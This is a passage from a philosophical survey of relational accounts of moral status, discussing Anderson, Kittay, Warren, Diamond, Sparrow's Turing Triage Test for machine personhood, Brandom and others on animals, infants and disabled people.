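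A defender of the property view can describe the same history differently. The deer always had a right to life, but hunters were justified in overriding it, or at least had an excuse, because they would otherwise have starved. The hunters acted permissibly on both descriptions, which differ over whether they had something to regret. If the deer had a right, its death was a wrong that necessity justified, and the hunter who killed it should have wished he could live without killing. On Anderson's account, a quick death in a necessary hunt violated no right.

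Her account is more plausible for rights to provision than for the right to life. It makes little sense to suppose that Stone Age horses had an unfulfilled right to veterinary care. But a deer had as much to lose by being killed then as it does now, so it is harder to see why its claim not to be shot should have begun when people learned to farm crops such as beans.

The historical claim also raises a question about where Anderson's "compelling reasons" come from. If animals do not yet have a right when people first become able to respect it, the reason to grant it must come from some value the animals had all along, not from the right itself.

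Anderson explains this value with what she calls a rational attitude theory of value, which she developed in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). It holds that something is valuable if it is rational to have a favourable attitude towards it. These attitudes differ in kind as well as in strength. People love their children, respect their opponents, admire a cathedral and find a hammer useful. It would be a mistake to treat a child as useful in the way a hammer is, however high a price one put on her. People express their attitudes through social norms, which vary between societies.

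This helps with the quarrel between the three movements. Sympathy is a rational response to an animal that suffers, respect to one with a will of its own, and wonder to a rainforest. All three can be rational at once, so nobody has to choose one of them as the only source of value. But an attitude doesn't establish a rule by itself. Someone who feels sympathy for starving dolphins has a reason to help them, but whether the dolphins have a right to anyone's help also depends on who can help and who has committed to doing so. Anderson can therefore say that animals matter in themselves and that their rights depend on social conditions.

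The theory has two difficulties. First, something has to make an attitude rational. If sympathy for a dolphin is rational because the dolphin can suffer, then a property of the dolphin explains why the dolphin matters, and society explains only what people have to do about it. Many defenders of the property view could accept that. Second, the theory does not rank the attitudes, so someone who feels both sympathy for Hawaii's feral pigs and wonder at the forest they are destroying still doesn't know whether to shoot them. Anderson admits she has no easy answers.

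### Can relations give strangers a reason?

McMahan's Martian is a problem for relational accounts because relations seem to give reasons only to those who stand in them. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the grounds of moral status, raise the same objection against Anderson, Kittay and Mary Anne Warren. If an infant's protection came from belonging to a species community, an infant ape would have no such protection against human beings, even if adult apes were as intelligent as we are. They think such an account describes the reasons of particular agents but doesn't explain moral status.

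Anderson can accept much of this, since she never claimed that everyone must feed a particular toddler. Rights to provision hold against a society, and a Martian outside that society may have no duty to help provide. But she does need to show that the Martian may not kill the toddler. Her first condition helps, because it depends on whether peace between the two is possible, not on whether they have met. A Martian could easily leave a human infant alone, so nothing in her account denies the infant a right against him.

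But the right would still depend on who the Martian was. Jaworska and Tannenbaum point out that on Anderson's view a rat might have no right to life against most people but be able to gain one against a rat lover, or an angel, who could live with it on good terms. Human infants would be in a similar position if some Martians could survive only by eating them. The infants couldn't negotiate, and the Martians couldn't live in peace with them without starving. By the reasoning that Anderson applies to early hunters, the infants would have no right against these Martians beyond protection from gratuitous cruelty. Their parents could object and perhaps strike a bargain, but then the infants' safety would depend on their parents. Most people would say that the infants have the same moral status whichever Martians they face.

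If Bell is right that relational facts can give agent-neutral reasons, the objection's main premise is false. But defenders of relational accounts still have to identify a relation that gives strangers a reason and explain why it does.

Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, notes that people cherish pet mice, experiment on laboratory mice and poison the mice in their kitchens, though all three have much the same capacities. Moral individualists conclude that people are being inconsistent. Delon agrees that like cases call for like treatment, but points out that this principle leaves open which similarities count. People could owe two mice different treatment because the mice have different relations, without violating the principle.

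Vulnerability is one of these relations because it depends on a being's surroundings. A dog on a motorway is vulnerable in a way that an exact copy of it on a farm is not. Fragility, by contrast, comes from a thing's own structure, so an exact copy of a fragile vase would be just as fragile anywhere. Breeders have made many domesticated animals dependent on people, and researchers have bred mice to develop cancer. Delon argues that everyone, not just the owner, has a reason to protect such an animal and owes that protection to the animal itself.

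The other source is what Delon calls reasonable partiality. My reason to give my cat special care is agent-relative, but a stranger has a reason not to interfere with that care. Similarly, parents can look after their children only if schools, hospitals and other people let them and help. Delon thinks strangers owe this support to the child as well as to the parents. If an owner neglects her cat, she wrongs the cat, and everyone has some reason to prevent the neglect.

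Both arguments show that relations can affect what strangers owe. Whether they affect moral status depends on what the term means. Delon treats a being's moral status as all the obligations others have towards it, so anything that changes those obligations changes its status. McMahan uses the term for what gives a being any claim on others. On his usage, the dog on the motorway matters because it can suffer, and the traffic only makes its claim urgent. A vase on a motorway is in just as much danger, but nobody owes it anything. Delon would agree about the vase, because he says that only beings for whom things can go well or badly have moral status. He contrasts them with the *Mona Lisa*, which people should value for itself but can't wrong. So vulnerability doesn't replace the capacity to suffer, and a defender of the property view could accept most of what Delon says about vulnerability.

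Delon also disagrees with Anderson about pests. Being a pest is a relation too, but he thinks disgust or convenience can't lower an animal's status, and that people must consider a mouse's capacities before getting rid of it.

### Some mother's child

Eva Kittay's account is more thoroughly relational. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, she describes an incident at the home where her daughter Sesha lives. Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and cerebral palsy, and can't speak or look after herself. The director of the agency that runs the home saw staff wheel Sesha, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her room along a corridor near the public area. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity and had another room prepared for her. The director later told Kittay that she had once worked in a large state institution where staff marched groups of naked men into a room and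 hosed them down.

Sesha may not have been embarrassed at all. If dignity came from the capacity to make choices, it would be hard to say what the director was protecting. Kittay looks for its source in care. Nobody survives infancy without being looked after, and she thinks that this devotion confers worth on the person who receives it. Her phrase for this is "some mother's child", where a mother is anyone, man or woman, who takes responsibility for a dependent person and treats that person's well-being as bound up with their own. She concludes that we all have equal dignity, since each of us is some mother's child.

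This suggests an answer to the Martian. Sesha's relation is to the people who cared for her, not to the Martian, but he can know about it just as he can know that she feels pain. Kittay adds that harming someone also violates the person who cared for them, though that would give the Martian only an indirect reason not to harm Sesha. The care gives him a reason for Sesha's own sake only if it has given her a worth that is now hers.

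Infants whom nobody has yet cared for are a problem for this account. Kittay answers that some people in our society would have taken in an abandoned infant, and that their willingness is enough to give the infant dignity. But she accepts that if nobody in a community would have done so, the infant did not yet have equal dignity, though it might share in a dignity that belongs to human beings as a group. This seems backwards, because an infant whom nobody wants needs protection more than any other, and it would be strange if a community could lower the infant's status by becoming more callous.

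It is also hard to see why care should confer worth. Kittay writes that only someone with intrinsic value is worthy of a carer's efforts. But if an infant already has that value, care doesn't create it, and if she doesn't, it is unclear why she deserves the effort. Kittay replies that care confers and acknowledges worth at the same time, but she leaves open what there is to acknowledge in a newborn. She also thinks that a tiger has its own dignity, neither greater nor less than ours, which people can respect by letting it roam and hunt. The tiger has this dignity even if nobody has cared for it, so care can't be the only source of dignity.

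More modest accounts give relations a smaller role. According to the encyclopedia, Bonnie Steinbock holds that being someone's child only strengthens a status that a conscious being already has. On this view, an unwanted infant who is conscious would still have at least some claim of her own. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* argues that most people with profound intellectual disabilities are persons in their own right, and appeals to their relations with other persons only for those who may not be.

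### Warren's mixed list

Warren (1997), in her book *Moral Status*, combines capacities and relations systematically. She argues that no single property can be the sole criterion of moral status and proposes seven principles. In outline they are as follows, and *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status* gives a summary:

1. Respect for life: nobody may kill or harm a living organism without a good reason that is consistent with the other principles.
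2. Anti-cruelty: nobody may kill a sentient being or make it suffer unless there is no other feasible way to pursue an aim that is consistent with principles 3 to 7 and important to human beings, or to others whose status is stronger than sentience alone could support.
3. Agents' rights: moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including the rights to life and liberty.
4. Human rights: human beings who are sentient but are not moral agents have the same rights as moral agents, within the limits of their own capacities and of principle 3.
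5. Ecological importance: living things, species and habitats that matter to an ecosystem can have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
6. Mixed communities: animals that belong to communities with human beings also have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
7. Transitivity of respect: moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status, as far as this is feasible and morally permissible.

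Each of the last three principles applies only within the limits set by the earlier ones. Anderson read Warren's book after drafting most of her essay and found that Warren had reached some of the same conclusions. For example, both think a pet has claims that a wild animal with the same mind lacks. But Warren starts from capacities. She holds that life, sentience and moral agency each give a being some status before anyone forms a relation with it, and that relations then add to this status. Anderson thinks relations can also reduce it, as they do for the rat.

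This gives Warren a better, though incomplete, answer to the Martian. The Martian would have to respect the rights of human adults because they are moral agents, and he could not kill an infant without an important reason because she is sentient. Under the fourth principle, the infant also has the same right to life as her parents. But Warren justifies that principle partly by the infant's place in human society, and the Martian could ask why this should matter to him. Under the seventh principle, he must also respect the status that her parents attribute to her, but this reason again depends on other people. So relations account for the difference in status between the infant and an equally sentient animal, and the Martian has no clear reason of his own to respect that difference.

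Warren also deals with the rats in the bedroom more simply than Anderson does. Her second principle lets a family kill them, without declaring a state of war, if a clean house is important enough and no gentler method is feasible. If someone invented a cheap trap that caught rats alive, and there were somewhere for them to live, the family would have to stop using poison. Anderson could agree, since peace with the rats would then be possible.

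## How shared concepts shape what a being is owed

Anderson and Warren decide what a family owes its rats by looking at how rats and people live together. Cora Diamond first considers what people take a rat, a pet or a human being to be. She thinks they learn this largely through practices such as naming children and burying the dead. In her view, anyone who ignores these practices will misunderstand what human beings owe to one another and to animals.

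### Why people don't eat their dead

Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, writes as a vegetarian who finds the usual arguments for vegetarianism obtuse. Singer and Regan ask why we kill animals for food but not human beings whose minds are no more capable. Diamond thinks this is the wrong place to begin, because we also don't eat amputated limbs or people who are already dead. A man who dies in a car accident might be good meat, and eating him would cause him no pain and would not violate his right to life. Yet people eat their dead only in extreme need or as part of a special ritual.

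Diamond thinks the distress people would feel at the thought of being eaten after their death can't explain why eating them is wrong. When someone stamps on another person's toe, the pain explains why stamping is wrong. But the thought of being eaten upsets people because of what it is to eat a person.

A vegetarian who relies only on animals' rights and suffering has no objection to eating a cow killed by lightning. If he also says that eating meat is morally like eating human flesh, he has to explain our reluctance to eat our own dead as squeamishness. Diamond thinks people who hear this argument sense that it leaves something out, even if they can't say what, and are right not to be convinced.

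Names are another example. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind calls a child "Girl number twenty". Diamond says his fault is that he treats a human being as something to number. This is different from cheating the girl of an inheritance, which would violate her rights and damage her interests. People also name their pets, let them into the house and talk to them, and so give them part of the character of a person. A pet rabbit has the same capacities as a rabbit killed for a stew, but people who ate their pets would not have pets in our sense of the word.

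Diamond's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People name one another, hold funerals and refuse to eat their dead, and no capacity or interest of the people concerned explains why.
2. People learn what a human being is partly by growing up with these practices.
3. So someone who has the concept already understands a human being as someone to name and mourn and not to eat. She did not first notice some property and then work out that it called for a name.
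4. Duties to human beings are like this too. They help to form the concept, and people do not infer them from what human beings are like.

If this is right, "she's a human being" is a complete answer to someone who asks why he shouldn't call the girl by a number. Studies of Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned some sign language, could not undermine that answer. They might show that people and animals differ less sharply than we thought, but Diamond says that people formed the idea of *the* difference between them while well aware of how similar they are.

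*Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (Gleeson, 2008) uses Diamond's paper against the common philosophical opinion that being human plays no important role in moral thinking. Diamond's examples make that opinion hard to maintain as a description of how people think. But how people learn a concept can differ from what justifies their using it. Children learn that fire is dangerous when adults pull them away from it, but it is dangerous because it burns. Diamond has to deny that any similar fact justifies how we use the concept of a human being. Her denial is plausible for funerals, which we hold for a two-day-old baby and not for a puppy, but less plausible for torture, where the victim's pain seems to be reason enough to stop.

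Diamond applies her view even to pain. She denies that we can say of something that, whatever concepts it falls under, it can suffer and so we ought not to make it suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett told her that this denial was so clearly false that she could not have meant it literally. She replied that such an appeal moves us only because we read our notions of a human being and an animal into it. In her view, moral obligations belong to human beings, who expect things of one another, and not to one species of animal among others. An appeal that erases this distinction therefore removes the basis for the obligation it asserts.

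This may show that the person who hears the appeal must think of herself as more than an animal, but not that she needs a concept for whatever is suffering. If she kicks a sealed crate and hears a scream, she has a reason to stop before she has any idea what is inside. Diamond could say that hearing the noise as a scream already means taking it to come from a fellow creature. Even so, the reason to stop seems to be that the kicking hurts whatever is in the crate.

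### Fellow creatures

For Diamond, a "fellow creature" is a being that, like us, is mortal and leads a life of its own, and whose company a person might seek. She finds the idea in Walter de la Mare's poem "Titmouse", which describes the bird as a "tiny son of life", and in Robert Burns's address to a mouse whose nest he has ploughed up. People arrive at this non-biological idea by extending to animals ways of thinking that belong first to human life. Feeding birds in winter is something like charity, and giving a hunted animal a sporting chance is something like fairness. Seeing circus tricks as an indignity to an animal involves a kind of respect for its independence.

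Seeing animals as fellow creatures doesn't automatically rule out eating them. One of Diamond's friends raises pigs, gives them quite a good life, and shoots and butchers them with a neighbour's help. His children take part, and the family thinks and talks about it a great deal. Diamond contrasts this with taking a chicken breast out of a supermarket freezer. Treating an animal as merely a stage in the production of meat doesn't fit the idea of a fellow creature. The notion of vermin depends on the same background, because people who call some animals vermin are withdrawing the consideration they think other animals should have, which is why they poison rats but would think it mean to poison a stag.

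Diamond uses an incident from George Orwell to explain how such an idea can change what someone does. In the Spanish Civil War, Orwell found he couldn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot Fascists, but he saw this man as a fellow creature. He had learned nothing new about the man's capacities. Another soldier might have fired and still understood why Orwell did not.

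Diamond admits that her approach can't persuade someone who has no fellow-creature response. She doesn't think Singer is better off, because he offers a principle of equality to any rational being, even a Martian, and she finds it comical to suppose that a Martian would be moved by it. But whether a Martian would be moved is a separate question from whether he has a reason. McMahan's Martian could be indifferent to an infant's pain and still have a reason not to cause it, and Diamond doesn't explain what that reason would be.

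She allows that people can be wrong about how far the idea extends. She had assumed friendship was possible with titmice but not with hippopotamuses. She says in a parenthesis in the same paper that recent films of whales and their Greenpeace rescuers show her view was probably too narrow.

Philosophers disagree about what the films could have taught Diamond. In *Cora Diamond on Ethics*, Just reviews a book of essays in which Ian Ground and Michael Bavidge argue that discoveries about animals can change our basic attitudes to them. They note that a critic could say the whales' psychological capacities made Diamond's change of mind possible. Just thinks the films touched her imagination instead, and that other people could watch them unmoved without misunderstanding the word "friendship". He compares this case with Hella Haasse's novel *The Black Lake*, in which the son of a Dutch plantation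 administrator believes that a Javanese boy, Oeroeg, is his friend. Both boys have every capacity that friendship needs, but one is a colonist and the other is colonised, and the friendship turns out to be an illusion.

The novel shows that the right capacities aren't enough for friendship, but they could still be necessary. McMahan imagines loving a garden snail called Cecil as his best friend, and says that Cecil is too insubstantial a creature for the relation to be important. If Greenpeace had filmed mechanical whales, Diamond would have had good reason to withdraw her parenthetical remark. Winther and Myskja, who ask what Diamond's idea implies for fish, also mention the growing evidence that fish have perceptual and social capacities like those of animals we already take seriously.

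### The bowl and the spoon

Anderson cites Diamond's paper with approval, and her own example of a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease shows more precisely how a moral claim can depend on shared meanings. The woman no longer recognises herself or anyone else. Her relatives visit the nursing home and find her naked, eating from a dinner bowl like a dog. We can add that the room is warm, the bowl is clean and the food is good. She is in no pain and can't feel humiliated. The relatives are still shocked, and Anderson imagines them protesting that the staff are treating the woman like an animal.

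To see what is wrong, a visitor must know that people cover their bodies in company and eat at a table, that dogs do neither, and that putting a person in a dog's place degrades her. Someone who knew everything about the woman's nervous system but nothing about these customs could list all her sensations and still miss the insult. This is why Anderson says such a claim makes sense only in a more complex conceptual world than that of the argument from marginal cases, which is based only on capacities and interests.

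Feeding a dog from the same bowl doesn't insult it. When a nurse dresses the woman and feeds her with a spoon, he gives her back her place among people who dress and eat in this way. A dog never had that place, so when it is dressed in a cardigan and fed with a spoon, it looks like a bad imitation of a human being, and the treatment mocks it. Anderson thinks we can make sense of mocking a dog only because we recognise that it has a dignity of its own, and that anyone would rightly be outraged at a fool who sprayed graffiti on its fur. The physical movements alone don't make an animal ridiculous, since a vet can feed a sick dog from a spoon and an owner can put a coat on a shivering greyhound without mocking either animal.

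A defender of the property view might say that the woman used to care about her appearance and that the staff are ignoring her earlier wishes. This is part of the wrong but can't be all of it. A woman with a profound cognitive disability from birth may never have had such wishes, and leaving her naked with a bowl would be no better. The relatives' distress can't be the whole explanation either, since they are distressed about what the staff have done to *her*.

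So what some claims require depends on a system of meanings. The case is weaker evidence that having moral status depends on such a system. Perhaps every sentient being has a claim to respect, and customs determine only what respecting each one involves. Anderson also says that human dignity is higher than a dog's, but the bowl example shows only that the woman and the dog are owed different things. And someone who knew nothing about table manners could see why it would be wrong for the staff to leave her bedsores untreated.

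### Gaita and Crary

Raimond Gaita gives more attention than Diamond to the individual. He holds that every human being is precious and irreplaceable in a way that nothing else in nature is, whether or not they have a distinctive personality. One way people recognise this is through remorse. Sparrow explains in *The Turing Triage Test* that, on Gaita's view, remorse focuses on the particular person one has wronged rather than the rule one has broken, and the victim's face or voice may haunt the wrongdoer for years.

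Gaita also disagrees with Diamond about where some of our concepts come from. Diamond describes the response to animals as an extension of an idea of human life. Gaita thinks, in a passage that Just discusses, that people form concepts such as intention in response to animals and human beings together. Someone who watches a cat stalk a bird sees what the cat is trying to do without borrowing the idea of intention from the human case. But Gaita thinks that animals have the relevant kind of individuality only to a lesser degree, and that insects have none.

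McMahan objects to Gaita's claim that this individuality is "groundless" and formed from our attachments. If it were, anything that somebody loved enough would seem to become precious. Gaita can partly answer this by appealing to remorse. A man who loves his car may be sad when he wrecks it, but it would be strange for him to feel that he had wronged it. The natural explanation, though, is that nothing matters to a car, which is a fact about the car rather than about our attachment to it.

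Alice Crary is more willing than Diamond to claim that moral understanding reveals how things objectively are. In The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?*, she points out that we often see what people think and feel in their eyes, faces and gestures, which a purely physical description of their movements would not capture. We see it only because we have some conception of what is important in human life, and that conception may be narrow or unjust. Someone who says that losing a child bothers "people like them" less has failed to see those people properly. People whose minds are unlike our own are especially hard to see well, and we may have to revise our ideas about what matters before we can.

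Burley (2020), in *We Are Human Beings, and We Value Human Life*, sets out the metaphysics behind this. Crary rejects the assumption that the real world is the ethically neutral one that the natural sciences describe. On her "broad naturalism", recognising that a creature is a human being, or an animal, already involves recognising something morally significant. Diamond, at least as Just reads her, doesn't think a new use of a moral concept needs such backing from the nature of reality. Burley is suspicious of the stronger claim because these philosophers choose examples that promote a particular moral vision and then imply that the examples reveal deep truths.

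Crary's claim makes it easier to say that someone who belittles another's grief is mistaken. But a defender of the property view would say so too, because the grief is real whether or not anyone notices it. Crary concludes that we are right to see all human beings as beings to whom things matter, and who "accordingly" merit concern. But if they merit concern because things matter to them, it is hard to see what being human adds, since things matter to a dog too.

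### Whether inquiry must begin with properties

Hans-Johann Glock also draws on Wittgenstein, but he thinks the "rational procedure" is to work out an animal's moral status from its morally relevant properties, chiefly its mental capacities. He accuses Diamond of replacing argument about animals with an appeal to our own moral experience and our wish to be virtuous, which he finds self-centred. Burley replies that this misdescribes Diamond, since "Titmouse" directs the reader's attention to a bird, not to the reader's own virtue. Glock has since accepted that it was a mistake to call her a virtue theorist.

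The worry that Cora Diamond has given up rational inquiry doesn't depend on that label. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock has accused her of wanting to replace moral philosophy with literature. In *Cora Diamond and the Moral Imagination*, Cordner and Gleeson (2016) reply that this accusation wrongly treats thought and feeling as separate. Suppose Bill forgets a meeting with Mary for the second time in a week, and she is furious. Mary's anger itself, as she stands in front of him, may make Bill understand what he has done and apologise. Many philosophers would instead look for the moral content of her anger in a judgment that any impartial observer could make. Cordner and Gleeson accept that anger can be uncalled-for. So people can assess such a response even though it didn't begin with a list of properties.

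Glock's procedure also requires first deciding which properties are morally relevant, and examining an animal can't settle that. Pain is an easy case, because anyone who has been in pain knows why it matters. It is less clear how studying a being's capacities could show that the ability to communicate raises its moral status.

Glock relies on communication to explain why human beings have a higher status than animals. He says simple gestures and facial expressions are enough, so people with severe cognitive disabilities qualify. But Burley points out that some people can't manage even these, such as people in a coma. To include them, Glock can appeal to little except the facts that we gave birth to them and that "we are human beings, and we value human life". Glock adds that if this makes him a speciesist, so be it. Burley concludes that Glock ends up with the view Diamond starts from. This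 is a good objection to Glock, but a stricter philosopher could keep Glock's procedure and give up the higher status, as McMahan does.

A reviewer suggested to Burley that Glock could appeal to the capacities that are normal for a species. McMahan argues against this kind of appeal by imagining that all human beings deserve Hell because of original sin, except for one woman whom God created without it. A just God would surely judge her by what she is like rather than by what is typical of her kind. If her standing isn't lowered by faults that are typical of human beings but that she lacks, it is hard to see why anyone else's should be raised by typical merits they lack.

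McMahan's main complaint against Diamond herself is that she never explains what "human" means if it isn't a biological term. In a later essay, *The Importance of Being Human*, Diamond says that a human being is someone with a human life to lead. On her view, a person who never develops reason still has such a life, and lacking reason is a terrible deprivation. McMahan's dog has no reason either, and he asks why the dog's life isn't a deprived human life too. The obvious answer is that the dog isn't biologically human, but Diamond can't say this if biology is irrelevant.

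Diamond could perhaps define "human being". Like a humanist, she could use biology to determine who is a human being in ordinary cases, and hold that our practices determine what it means to be one. Similarly, a birth certificate establishes whose daughter someone is without explaining why daughters matter. Diamond also says she isn't looking for a property that would justify solidarity with people who have severe disabilities, because she thinks none is needed. So McMahan is asking for a justification that she has argued we don't need. This doesn't refute him, but their dispute is then about whether such a justification is necessary, and the lack of a definition can't settle that.

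McMahan also doubts that the practices deserve so much trust. We hold a funeral for a newborn baby who dies, but we usually discard a dead late-term fetus, though it may be older and more developed. He suspects that if doctors found that eating a small part of a corpse greatly prolonged life, we would soon mind it no more than we mind transplants. He says he would eat human flesh himself, though with the utmost repugnance, if a lunatic would otherwise kill his dog.

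These examples show that the practices can change and that other reasons can outweigh them. Diamond can accept both points, since she mentions that people eat their dead in extreme need. McMahan's repugnance gives her some support, because it suggests that he would be overriding a reason he still feels. His stronger argument is that, if our concepts contain our ancestors' moral views, we can form better ones. Diamond tries to do something like this for animals when she asks readers to see them as fellow creatures. She and McMahan disagree about whether anyone could form the better concept from facts about capacities alone.

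### Whether anyone could seriously call a machine a person

We can't use biology to settle whether a machine has moral status. In *Can machines be people?*, Sparrow (2012) uses "person" for anything that would be at least as wrong to kill as a healthy human adult. He asks what it would take for someone to sincerely regard a machine as a person.

In 2004, Sparrow devised a test for when machines are persons. A fire cuts the power to a hospital, and the senior medical officer can keep only one of two patients on life support. She chooses, and the other dies. Then the battery of the hospital's diagnostic AI, which can converse like a human being, begins to fail, and the AI starts to draw on the power keeping the surviving patient alive. It begs to go on existing. Switching it off will destroy it permanently, but if she does nothing, both the patient and the AI will be lost. Sparrow proposes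 that machines will be persons when this second choice is a moral dilemma of roughly the same difficulty as the first.

In that earlier paper, Sparrow argues that the property view leads to an absurd result. If being a person consists in self-awareness, reasoning and having long-term projects, engineers who could give a machine these capacities could presumably make them greater than any human's. The officer would eventually have to save the machine every time. But this follows only if moral status keeps rising with capacity. If personhood only requires reaching a threshold, the patient and the machine could have equal claims, and the officer would face the dilemma that the test requires.

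Sparrow's own account relies on Gaita. The first choice is a dilemma partly because remorse for the patient who died could haunt the officer for the rest of her life. For the second choice to be like it, remorse towards the machine would have to make sense, and in 2004 he thought it could not. He imagines a machine like a filing cabinet that shows its feelings through patterns of lights. The engineer explains which pattern means pain and which means happiness, and later rushes back to say that she was reading from the wrong manual. We then have to wonder whether she is right this time, and whether the machine feels anything at all. Sparrow thinks that no study of its structure or behaviour could answer this. With people the doubt doesn't normally arise, because we wince when someone cracks her head without first inferring that she has a mind. He thinks the doubt would arise even with an android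 that had a human face, once we knew that somebody had designed it.

The case of a paralysed woman who communicates through a device makes this argument less convincing. A nurse with the wrong key to her signals might mistake her pain for comfort, but discovering the error wouldn't make him wonder whether she felt anything at all. So an arbitrary code isn't enough to produce that doubt. The nurse is certain because he already knows she is human, which fits Sparrow's view of how we understand one another. But this also means that Sparrow's case against the android depends on its being an artefact, and he doesn't show that a designed thing cannot feel, only, at most, that we would find it hard to stop doubting that it does.

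The 2012 paper puts more weight on the difference between what people can say and what they can seriously mean. People say that their laptop is distressed or that their robot pet is bored. To find out whether they mean it, Sparrow would look at what else they do, such as whether they would bury a robot and mark its grave, or need comfort from their friends after "killing" one. Diamond describes practices of this kind, and someone who took part in none of them would probably be using a figure of speech.

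Even sincere mourning wouldn't settle the matter, since a clever design might have fooled the mourner. Sparrow compares such a mourner to the people who looked through weak telescopes and reported canals on Mars. The officer's sense of a dilemma therefore counts only if it is reasonable. But Sparrow concedes that asking whether it is reasonable to care about a machine's "death" is the same as asking whether the machine has moral standing. So the test can't detect persons, but it does clarify that anyone who calls a machine a person must accept that it might sometimes be reasonable to let a human being die to save the machine.

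Sparrow argues that "person", "death" and "remorse" are the only concepts with which we could recognise a machine as a person, and that they lose their sense when we detach them from the circumstances in which people seriously use them. This is his answer to the objection that it is bigoted to make a machine's standing depend on whether we can recognise it. His claim is about these concepts, not about how people happen to react, since their reactions may be wrong. He leaves open whether there could be machines with moral standing that human beings were unable to recognise.

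What people can seriously mean may also change. Sparrow says machines would first have to become capable of far richer and subtler relationships than a conversation test requires, but he doesn't argue in this paper that they never could. Diamond understood the word "friendship" well when she thought it could not extend to an animal like a hippopotamus. Films of whales, rather than more thought about the word, made her doubt this.

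## Being able to take part in shared practices

Sparrow looks at how people respond to a machine, such as whether they would mourn it, while other philosophers look at what a being can do together with people. A woman can make a promise and keep it, a dog can learn to stay off the sofa, and a newborn baby can do neither. If moral status depends on taking part in practices like these, then which beings have it depends on which practices count and how well a being must be able to join in.

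### Rights, duties and promises

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked how persons fit into the world that science describes. He set a demanding standard, on which seeing someone as a person means seeing him as bound to oneself and others by rights and duties. Suppose someone says that a soldier wanted to go home, thought it his duty to stay, and had to march because his officers made him. Sellars thinks that the speaker both describes the soldier and treats him as a person.

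Giladi (2022) explains in *Persons, Peirceish, perfidious pluralism* that the "something more" is an intention. A community's most general shared intentions, which have the form "We shall do such-and-such in these circumstances", define what counts as right or wrong among its members. Sellars says that recognising even a dolphin or a Martian as a person requires thoughts of this form, so species is no barrier. He also thinks that no scientific description could replace these thoughts, because describing someone and intending something are different acts.

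Infants are hard to include in the "we" that shares an intention. When parents resolve "We shall never leave the baby alone in the bath", the resolution is about the baby, but she doesn't help make it. Sellars comes close to defining a person as a being that has intentions, and a newborn has none of this kind. Quill Kukla and Mark Lance, whom Giladi quotes, suggest a partial answer. They think people become and remain persons through a continuing exchange of hails and acknowledgements. Parents greet a baby and ask her questions long before she can reply, and this is partly how she learns to reply. So treating her as a partner makes sense as a way of helping her become one. This reasoning doesn't as easily explain why a man whose profound cognitive disability will always prevent him from replying should also count as a person.

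Robert Brandom draws on Kant and Hegel to develop Sellars's approach. In *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition* (2015), he credits Kant with the idea that selves are above all beings who can undertake responsibilities and exercise authority. Responsibility and authority are examples of what Brandom calls normative statuses. He takes from Hegel the idea that people create these statuses by recognising one another.

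Suppose Anna borrows Ben's ladder and promises to return it by Saturday. She decides whether to make the promise, but once she has made it she can't decide alone what it requires. If she leaves the ladder at the end of his street, Ben can tell her that she hasn't returned it. If Anna's opinion were the only one that counted, she could never break her promise, and so it wouldn't bind her to anything. Houlgate (2013) quotes Brandom making the same general point, that I choose whether to commit myself, but others, whom I have at least implicitly authorized to do so, hold me to that commitment.

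Ben's authority has limits too. If he announces that the promise also obliges Anna to clean his gutters, she can hold him to what they agreed. Brandom therefore warns against thinking that people's attitudes have total authority over the statuses they create. Each party also has to recognise the other as someone who can do all this, so a parrot that had learned to say "I promise" wouldn't take on an obligation by saying it.

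This account explains promises well, but it is a theory of commitment and authority, not of who can be wronged. Anna must also take care not to drop the ladder on a baby in the next garden, who can't hold her to anything. A defender of the recognition view could say that the parents hold Anna to this on the baby's behalf. The law often gives someone a claim that only other people can enforce. If a grandmother leaves money to an infant, a trustee looks after it, and a court can make him repay what he steals, though the infant knows nothing about it. But the trustee owes the money to the infant because her grandmother left it to her, not because she takes part in any shared practice. If the baby in the garden has a claim of her own, something besides mutual recognition must explain it, and the same is true of an adult with a profound cognitive disability.

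### Horses and dogs

Anderson requires much less than the ability to make promises. When sceptics argue that animal rights depend on reciprocity, defenders of animals usually point to infants, who have rights without being able to reciprocate. Anderson explores a different answer, that some animals can reciprocate. She takes her examples from Vicki Hearne's *Adam's Task* (1986).

Hearne describes a beginner on a horse. The horse feels every twitch of the rider's muscles and keeps trying to make sense of the twitches, though it can't tell whether they mean anything. The rider misses most of what the horse is signalling, but notices some of it because a horse is so big. With a good instructor and some courage, the two gradually learn to understand each other by touch, until riding becomes something they do together.

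Hearne's dog Salty earned the freedom of the house by learning not to make many messes or jump uninvited onto people's laps, and to leave other people's food dishes alone. Hearne remarks that her own freedom of the house depends on much the same conditions. The owner also has to earn her authority over the dog, which she can do only by giving coherent commands and taking responsibility for the dog.

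A dog might stop obeying an owner whose commands contradict each other, much as Ben might stop lending Anna his ladder. But the dog can't object that "off the sofa" was never meant to include the old armchair. So the dog and its owner can adjust to each other even though the dog can't dispute what the owner is entitled to expect. For Anderson, this mutual adjustment is all the reciprocity that rights require, and it matters for the same reason that the possibility of peace does.

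Newborn babies don't adjust their behavior to other people. A baby wakes her parents several times a night, and correcting her makes no difference. On Anderson's view, her right to care comes from being born into society and doesn't depend on mutual adjustment. The same view applies to a man with a profound cognitive disability who will never learn to adjust to others.

Anderson gives even house rats a lower standing only because they can't adjust and their interests are essentially opposed to ours. A baby's demands are exhausting, but her interests aren't essentially opposed to her parents'. So on Anderson's own view, no one loses their basic rights just because they can't adjust.

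The ability to adjust is better at explaining additional rights, such as the freedom of the house. Even here, some claims must exist before the ability does. Hearne thinks that dogs, like children, have a right to correction, because without it they can't learn what they need to know to be free. An untrained puppy must already have this right before it has learned to take part in anything, though it does have the capacity to learn.

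### Metz's capacity for friendship

Thaddeus Metz bases moral status on such a capacity. *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2011) begins with a saying common in sub-Saharan Africa, "A person is a person through other persons". In this tradition, people become persons in the full sense by developing good character through living in community with others. Metz uses the idea of community to explain moral status, but he doesn't want to deny that status to people of bad character.

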